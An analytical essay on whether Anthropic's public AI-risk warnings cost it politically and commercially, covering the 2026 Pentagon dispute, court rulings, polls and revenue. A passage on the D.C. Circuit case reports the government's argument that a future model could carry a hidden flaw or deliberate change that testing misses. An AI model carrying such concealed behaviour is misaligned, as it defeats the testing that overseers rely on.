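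Amodei's meeting with Trump in Japan was also less of an honor than some accounts suggest. Kahn wrote in June 2026 that Amodei had joined Trump on the trip, but Kahn's December 2025 profile said only that Amodei had attended a dinner during the visit. Anthropic announced that Amodei had traveled to Tokyo to meet the prime minister and customers as the company opened its first Asia-Pacific office. OpenAI's Brockman was also among the guests expected at Trump's business dinner in Tokyo on 28 October, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Dines With Apple, Salesforce Chiefs at Tokyo Dinner* (2025).

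Anthropic's largest loss in 2025 may have been its influence, though nobody can measure it. Albergotti thought in May that an AI company could best affect federal policy by influencing the president's executive orders, which requires good relations with the people who write them. Amodei spent 4 December in Washington trying to repair those relations. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that he met administration officials and senators from both parties. A spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive", but the administration still saw the company as a drag on the country's technological lead over China.

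Amodei told Kahn that agreeing with everything officials wanted could probably "benefit us in business in some way", but that this was not what the company was about.

### Why OpenAI fared better

OpenAI had also warned the public about AI. In 2023, Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for advanced models, and in June 2025 he said that whole categories of jobs might disappear, but the administration still treated him as a partner.

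OpenAI had worked hard to win the administration over. Sherwood News' *Here are the Trump ties among the tech leaders who had dinner* lists Altman's $1 million gift to Trump's inauguration and his White House announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. Altman and Brockman attended the September dinner. Brockman and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, and Kahn described Brockman as its largest single donor. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, came from Democratic politics but had won admirers around Trump by fighting crypto regulation.

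Musk is an even better example of someone who warned about AI without angering Trump's circle. He had backed a pause in AI development and SB 1047, yet he became one of Trump's closest advisers. The two later fell out in public, but Musk's company xAI received the same Pentagon award as Anthropic.

Neither warning about AI nor an old quarrel with Trump was therefore enough to make a company an enemy of the White House. Trump had once called Zuckerberg a criminal and threatened him with life in prison. Zuckerberg then put a Trump ally on Meta's board, loosened its moderation of posts and gave money to the inauguration. By September 2025 he was sitting to Trump's right at dinner. Amodei could perhaps have made people forget the "feudal warlord" post in the same way.

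Donations were correlated with access. Sherwood News described 15 dinner guests' ties to Trump, and nine of those guests had given to his inauguration or worked for a company that had. But the White House also invited people who could promise large investments, and the biggest companies could both donate and invest. The guest list alone is not enough to determine how much the donations helped them gain access.

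The comparison with OpenAI has a similar limit, because the two companies differed in much more than their donations. Altman's warnings about jobs were vaguer than Amodei's, and he rejected Amodei's forecast of job losses. OpenAI did not openly support SB 53, and The Decoder cited reports that it had used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters. It also had a looser policy on surveillance and no comparable reputation for hiring Biden officials. Any of these differences could have helped OpenAI with the White House.

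The order of events in 2025 suggests that Anthropic's lobbying for state laws and refusal to flatter the president hurt it more with the White House than its warnings did. White House staff were already angry about the lobbying when Amodei forecast mass job losses, and Sacks said in October that state regulation was the real issue. The effect of the warnings is hard to isolate, however, because no leading AI developer forecast job losses as loudly as Anthropic while donating to Trump and supporting the moratorium. Nor did any lobby for state laws and refuse to flatter the president while saying nothing about AI's dangers.

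Even supporting regulation was not always treated as disloyal. On the day of the White House dinner, Senator Josh Hawley told a conservative conference that the government should inspect all frontier AI systems to understand what technology companies "plan to build and destroy". His proposal went well beyond SB 53. Hawley was one of Trump's closest allies in Congress, so he could criticize the industry much more harshly than Amodei without looking like an opponent of the president.

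## Government action against Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic lost some influence and a few invitations in 2025 because of the administration's hostility. In 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, and an export control order took two of its newest models offline.

Officials may act against a company to punish it for what its leaders say, to punish it for refusing their terms, or to regulate it because they believe its warnings. These motives are hard to separate in Anthropic's case because it publicly refused the Pentagon's terms and gave the dangers of AI as its reason.

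### The contract terms

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this history. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 agreement with the company.

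That fall, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

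The Pentagon reasonably objected that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers for how it uses force. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Officials would not want to make that call during a military operation.

Anthropic's beliefs about the dangers of AI helped cause this dispute, since a company that thought its models were safe for every purpose would have had less reason to refuse. But Anthropic could have refused the same two uses without making those beliefs public. The job forecast had no bearing on the contract.

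### Trump's order and the designation

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. That label bars a company's products from defense work and is normally used for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would imply that Claude was essential to the military rather than a danger to it.

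Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Sources give different dates for the designation because it took several steps. Hegseth announced it on 27 February and made the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each citing a different law.

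Agencies obeyed quickly. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude, which it had made available to all its staff in December, and the General Services Administration suspended the models it had praised the previous August. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than it stood to lose from the Pentagon agreement alone.

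Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to make the military obey its terms of service. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. Both men attacked the company's ideology as well as its terms, but neither mentioned job losses, state AI laws or catastrophic risk in these posts. This suggests that the warnings of 2025 were not an important cause of the government's action.

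### Judge Lin's injunction

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one of the two designations. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she wrote that the record "supports an inference" that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government's contracting position in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

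A preliminary injunction is a temporary order, so at that stage Lin had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. She also delayed her order for seven days so the government could appeal, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*.

Lin objected that the measures went far beyond ending a contract. Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Hegseth's order would have barred a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot from being a defense contractor. She noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

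The most important evidence of retaliation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March to justify the designation. He said the risk had grown during the negotiations. Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in the law and, he claimed, had asked for a role in approving operations. He wrote that it then used the talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

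A supplier's remarks to reporters do not make its software more likely to fail, so Michael probably included them because the criticism itself had angered the Pentagon.

### Which speech was protected

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had also violated its right to notice and a chance to respond. A month earlier, she had told government lawyers that their record had "gotten worse" over time, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

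The speech Lin protected was fairly narrow. It consisted of Amodei telling Hegseth which uses of Anthropic's AI he would not allow and why, and then discussing the disagreement in public. The government argued that this was part of a contract negotiation, so no protected speech was involved. Lin answered that Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, and that this is a matter of public concern even when a contract is at stake.

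The government also argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Its lawyers said that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years and that officials acted only after he refused their terms. This is a good argument against blaming the 2025 warnings for the government's actions. The district court rejected it as an answer to the retaliation claim, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company a risk. Nobody in the government's record called it one until the dispute had reached the press.

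Lin also relied on the timing of the punishment, which came one day after Amodei's public statement. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems because Hegseth had set the deadline and threatened the designation two days before the statement. Press coverage had begun before the threat, so publicity may still have provoked it, but the timing alone does not distinguish anger at the refusal from anger at the publicity. Michael's memo is better evidence because he mentioned the press in it.

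Other facts make it doubtful that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Amodei's memo attacking OpenAI leaked the same day, too late to have caused the determination, although it reportedly hardened the Pentagon's position.

In Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, Elizabeth Nolan Brown argues that the extra punishment came because Anthropic said no "forcefully and publicly". This fits Lin's findings well. If Anthropic had refused quietly, it might still have lost the contract, but probably not its business with every other agency.

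### When warnings about AI become an argument against the company

The dispute is linked to Anthropic's broader warnings in two ways. First, the government included Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in the record supporting its actions. The essay repeats the job forecast, but Lin discussed its passages on surveillance and autonomous weapons, in which Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent governments from abusing AI.

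The second link is that Clark and Amodei had both said nobody fully understands how AI models work. Government lawyers made a similar argument in court in July, saying that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that they create a security problem.

Michael had originally warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The government then argued instead that a future model might contain a hidden flaw or a deliberate change that tests would miss.

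This argument is consistent with Anthropic's warnings about opaque models, but it is a poor reason to single out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's "black box" model. Only the government's distrust of Anthropic's leaders was specific to the company, and much of the evidence for that distrust was the leaders' public statements.

### The appeals court disagrees

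The government made the other designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review exclusions under that law, so Lin could not rule on that designation.

On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the supply-chain risk designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges also said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the determination, according to the order as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

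On 25 September, the judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority opinion is the main evidence that the government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms and not for speaking. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic's AI safety advocacy as protected speech but found that the Pentagon excluded the company because it refused an essential contract term, "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation".

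| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Cause of the designation | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
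| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could be a risk under the 2018 law even if it acted with "noble intentions", because that law's definition depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives.

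The courts also focused on different speech. Lin asked whether officials had punished Amodei for airing the contract dispute, while the D.C. Circuit passage concerns Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The support for regulation may have played no part, and the public criticism may have made the punishment worse. But the D.C. Circuit found that the refusal was enough to explain the exclusion, and Lin found that it was not.

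Katsas's best argument was that even if Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon already has, it decides how to train the next version of Claude, which the Pentagon will soon need because AI improves so quickly. He had raised this at the hearing in May, saying that AI three months later would be "totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which reduces the risk, but testers could still miss a flaw.

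The Pentagon was also concerned because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put into the record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and said the company had raised concerns with the contractor, Palantir. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

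Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She argued that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that honestly and openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the danger extends beyond executives who warn about AI to any supplier that disputes terms with the Pentagon.

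Neither case is finished. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar it from defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

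In August, Judge Lin in California ruled against Trump's government-wide order and the section 3252 designation. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government's appeal against the March injunction was already on hold because both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

### The June export control order

While the government's lawyers were calling Anthropic untrustworthy, the government was also asking for the company's help. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used its new Mythos model to defend computer systems against attack. It had already briefed senior officials on the model. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together, and around that time news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. In this case, officials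 apparently believed what Anthropic told them about a powerful model and wanted access to it.

In June, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both were offline until about the end of the month. The order followed a failure of the safeguards against misuse.

Officials used Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of its models to support the order. Anthropic had said its technology could help people cause mass deaths and wanted the government to keep advanced chips out of China, so it was in a weak position to object when officials restricted access to a model whose safeguards had failed. The government came closer to accepting Anthropic's warnings with this order than with any other action it took against the company in 2026.

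Competing accounts attributed the government's action to personality clashes and missed calls. Safety concerns and poor relations could both have played a part, since officials with a real safety concern might have settled it less drastically with a company they got along with. One test would be whether they treat a competitor's model the same way after a similar failure. The models returned within weeks, which could mean either that the safety problem was fixable or that the two sides had started talking again.

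Anthropic's public warnings were one reason for the order, but the underlying problem was a failed safeguard. A developer that had never warned of danger would still have had to explain the failure, though it could more easily have argued that the failure was minor.

### Senator Moreno and the stock offering

The clearest objection to what Amodei said, rather than to a contract or a failed safeguard, came from Congress. In October 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote a letter calling Amodei's talk "panic-inducing". Because the letter had no legal force, it harmed Anthropic much less than the Pentagon's designation did.

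Because of its timing, the complaint had a different meaning from Huang's and Sacks's in 2025. Statements that alarm workers and voters can also affect what investors will pay for a company's shares. Critics had called the job forecast an advertisement for Claude, but calling it "panic-inducing" suggests that it frightens people away.

Silence would also have been risky for Anthropic at that point. US securities rules require a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks to its business. If Amodei believes that AI could cause mass unemployment or a catastrophe, and that governments might respond by restricting AI, investors have good reason to want to know. An executive who described graver risks to investors than to the public would invite a more serious accusation than causing panic.

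### The White House in autumn 2026

On 29 September, four days after the Pentagon won in the D.C. Circuit, Amodei attended a meeting at the White House, which had left him out of its dinner for technology leaders a year earlier. His attendance shows that neither his warnings nor his lawsuit had shut him out completely. However, the designation remained in force, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing two weeks later.

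Trump's comments on AI risk also varied that autumn. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Less than three weeks later he announced an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

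Amodei's meeting fell between the "hoax" remark and the task force, but the timing alone does not show that he changed Trump's mind. Models were becoming more capable, and the safeguard failure in June had given officials a direct reason to worry. It is still hard to argue that this administration considered warning about AI unforgivable in itself, because the president was now giving a milder version of the same warning.

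Trump's views on how to respond had changed much less. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He was closer to Amodei on the dangers of AI than on the laws Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's support for such laws had angered the White House since the fight over the moratorium.

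## How the public and customers responded

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, the chief investment officer of Atreides Management, argued on Sacks's podcast, All-In, that warnings like Amodei's had helped turn Americans against AI and its data centers. According to Kahn, Baker worried that this hostility was making business difficult for AI companies and would endanger America's lead in the technology. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026) reported that Baker also wrote on X that Amodei should "make an effort to be a more positive advocate for his own industry".

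Two rival chief executives had similar complaints. In April, Altman dismissed Amodei's talk of a "serious employment crisis" as "fear-based marketing" and added that doomerism hadn't helped, according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). In August, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was surprised that many AI developers' discourse was "so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, took this as a likely jab at Amodei and thought all these executives were treating a problem with their products as one with their messaging.

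Altman partly repeated the old complaint that the warnings are hype, while Baker thought they drove people away. Both could be right, because the people who buy Claude for businesses are mostly not the voters who oppose a local data center.

Baker also repeated a rumor that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas called this "completely false". Baker thanked him for the correction but said that several "very serious people" in Silicon Valley believed some version of the rumor, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*.

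### Amodei's "crisis of trust"

Amodei accepted that AI is unpopular and considered this a serious problem, but he denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. He called it "a crisis of trust" that began decades before AI, in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He also denied that his own message had been mostly negative, and pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay about AI's possible benefits. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) adds that Amodei blamed social media clips for making him sound gloomier than he is.

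He thought "a glitzy marketing campaign" would fail because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). In his view, the most accurate criticism of Anthropic and other AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Until they did, he wrote, being honest about the risks would do no more harm to the industry's credibility than ignoring them, and might do less.

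In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll did not ask about Amodei separately, so it does not show whether his candor has earned him more trust than his rivals have.

His remedy may also be too optimistic. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans in September were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs, and that they wanted to slow its development without stopping it. People who already expect AI to help cure diseases can still fear losing their jobs to it.

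### Opinion before and after the forecast

The longest series of comparable polls gives little evidence that Amodei's 2025 warnings turned Americans against AI, because most of the rise in concern came before his job forecast of 28 May 2025. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 50% in June 2025, about two weeks after the forecast, and 52% a year later.

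ChatGPT came out just before that jump, so many people were seeing for the first time what AI could do. The jump also coincided with an earlier round of warnings, including the open letter calling for a six-month pause and Altman's testimony to the Senate. Pew's figures therefore rule out Amodei's 2025 statements as the cause of the general unease, but they do not rule out that warnings from AI leaders have an effect.

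Questions about jobs give Baker a better case.

| Question | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% (August 2024) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will probably reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
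| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |

The April 2025 survey by Quinnipiac University (2026) is the best baseline because it came out six weeks before the forecast. Within a year, the share of people who expected AI to reduce job opportunities had risen by 14 points. The share who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose by 11 points, matched by a seven-point fall in the share with no opinion and a four-point fall in the share expecting more good than harm.

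Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The timing allows for Amodei's forecast to be one cause of the increase.

Amodei's forecast was only one of several possible influences on public opinion. Over the same period, employers hired fewer beginners in occupations exposed to AI, and more people began using the technology. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%. Most Americans also expected job losses before Amodei warned of them and attached a number. Gallup put the share at 75% in 2023, and McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, note that job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in 2021.

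Young adults' opinions changed the most. Among people under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in June 2025 and 55% in June 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. Concern among people aged 50–64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%, which helps explain why the national figure barely moved. Amodei's forecast was mainly about young people, so they had reason to pay attention to it. But their own trouble getting hired probably contributed more to their concern, since half of the increase since 2024 had already appeared by June 2025, about two weeks after the interview.

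People are also much less worried about their own jobs than about other people's. In March 2026, 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% the previous April. That 30% is less than half the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities in general.

### The warnings of September 2026

Another test of whether such warnings affect public opinion came in September 2026, when an Anthropic employee who had been there for four months warned that AI could end humanity. The warning was louder than Amodei's, drawing 142 million views on X alone, according to Axios. A Quinnipiac poll published at the end of that month found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

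Views on the pace of development were just as steady. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% said "too fast". The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the results are only roughly comparable, but a warning that reached tens of millions of people had no obvious effect on either result. The questions did not ask about extinction, so fear of it may have risen.

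A survey experiment could separate the effect of a warning from the effect of other news. Researchers would show Amodei's forecast to a randomly chosen half of their respondents, then compare the two halves' worry about jobs, trust in AI companies and support for regulation. This would only measure the effect of reading the forecast once, whereas Baker was complaining about years of repetition.

### Opinion in other countries

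Amodei's interviews were available worldwide, and attitudes toward AI vary by region. Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that most people in the United States think AI's effect on society today is mixed, while 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

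The differences between countries suggest that an AI executive's prediction of disaster is not enough to turn a country against the technology. This evidence is weaker than the American polls, because Amodei gave his forecast to an American outlet about American jobs, and people in Jakarta or São Paulo probably heard much less about it. The differences still suggest that local conditions, such as the job market or trust in business and government, affect how people respond to AI.

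### What Americans are worried about

Our World in Data, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), compared five surveys and found a negative balance in every one. The size of the majority depends heavily on the wording, especially for the worst outcomes:

- In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

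- In October, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues.

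It is easy to say you are "concerned" about extinction, since even a small chance of it is concerning. Still, a third of the country is a remarkable share to see a high risk of it. Jain's poll suggests that people can accept the warning and still vote on other issues, so sharing developers' fears may not make the public demand action, if that is what Clark hoped.

The ABC News poll, conducted with The Washington Post and Ipsos, gives the best ranking of people's worries. It found that 73% of respondents rated the hacking of secure computer systems a high risk, 65% the elimination of many jobs, 62% people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% greater economic inequality. About twice as many people worried about job loss as about extinction. Amodei has warned about several of these risks, but the ranking cannot show where people got their fears. Overall, 57% said AI was bad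 for society, while people split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

Opposition to data centers has more ordinary causes. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. Asked for their reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental impact had also grown over the previous year. Baker could be partly right, since a resident who fears for their job may fight a data center harder and mention only the electricity bill, but a more optimistic message from Amodei would not have reduced electricity costs.

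The public also largely agrees with Anthropic about regulation. In the September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, based on an earlier survey, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Baker's claim that Amodei had "lost the argument" over regulation may be true of Silicon Valley or the White House, but it is not true of voters.

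### Customers kept buying

Anthropic's sales grew rapidly throughout the dispute. Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to about $65 billion by August 2026. The table combines figures from Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Benzinga and Kahn with the October 2025 and October 2026 rates given earlier. The growth rates are approximate because the sources give only the month.

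| Month | Annualized revenue | Average monthly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1.4 billion | – |
| May 2025 | $3 billion | 46% |
| July 2025 | $4.5 billion | 22% |
| October 2025 | $7 billion | 16% |
| December 2025 | $9 billion | 13% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 39% |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | 11% |
| October 2026 | $80 billion | 11% |

Anthropic's growth slowed in percentage terms after the May 2025 job forecast, whereas it might have picked up if the forecast had worked as an advertisement. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. Anthropic grew fastest in the two months before the forecast and in the first months of 2026.

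The Pentagon dispute happened during that second burst, so the government's attack on Anthropic clearly did not scare off most of its customers. Some people may have chosen Claude because they admired Amodei's refusal, but they could not have accounted for much of the increase. A million such people paying $20 a month would have added $240 million a year, less than 1% of the $38 billion rise in annualized revenue between December and May.

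Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies that build Claude into their own products. Kahn attributes Anthropic's growth partly to demand for its coding tools. A software firm choosing a model cares mainly about whether the code works, so it has little reason to punish or reward Amodei for what he says about unemployment.

Anthropic could absorb any sales it lost over the warnings, but its growth does not show whether it lost any, because nobody knows how much it would have sold if Amodei had kept quiet. If the warnings and the fights that followed had reduced sales by a tenth, annualized revenue in August would otherwise have been about $72 billion. The company would have lost $7 billion a year in revenue and still grown very fast.

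Anthropic's growth cannot show that its candor about AI's dangers helped, because the company improved its models and sold better coding tools at the same time. A fair test would need a competitor with equally good products whose chief executive said less about those dangers.

The effect on hiring is even harder to measure. Albergotti guessed in 2025 that opposing the White House would make the company more attractive to researchers. The employee behind September's viral warning had joined that spring, so Anthropic was at least still attracting people who shared its leaders' fears, though it also had to deal with the reaction to what these employees said in public.

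Public hostility could later reduce Anthropic's revenue if local opposition makes data centers slower or more expensive to build. The company expects to bring in $190–200 billion in 2028, according to Benzinga, and it cannot serve that many customers without far more computing power. Such opposition would hurt Anthropic's competitors too. Fortune (2026) also complained that by constantly linking Anthropic with safety, Amodei implies that the rest of the industry is unsafe. This helps explain why rival executives object so strongly to his warnings, since their companies would be harmed by any backlash without getting credit for honesty.
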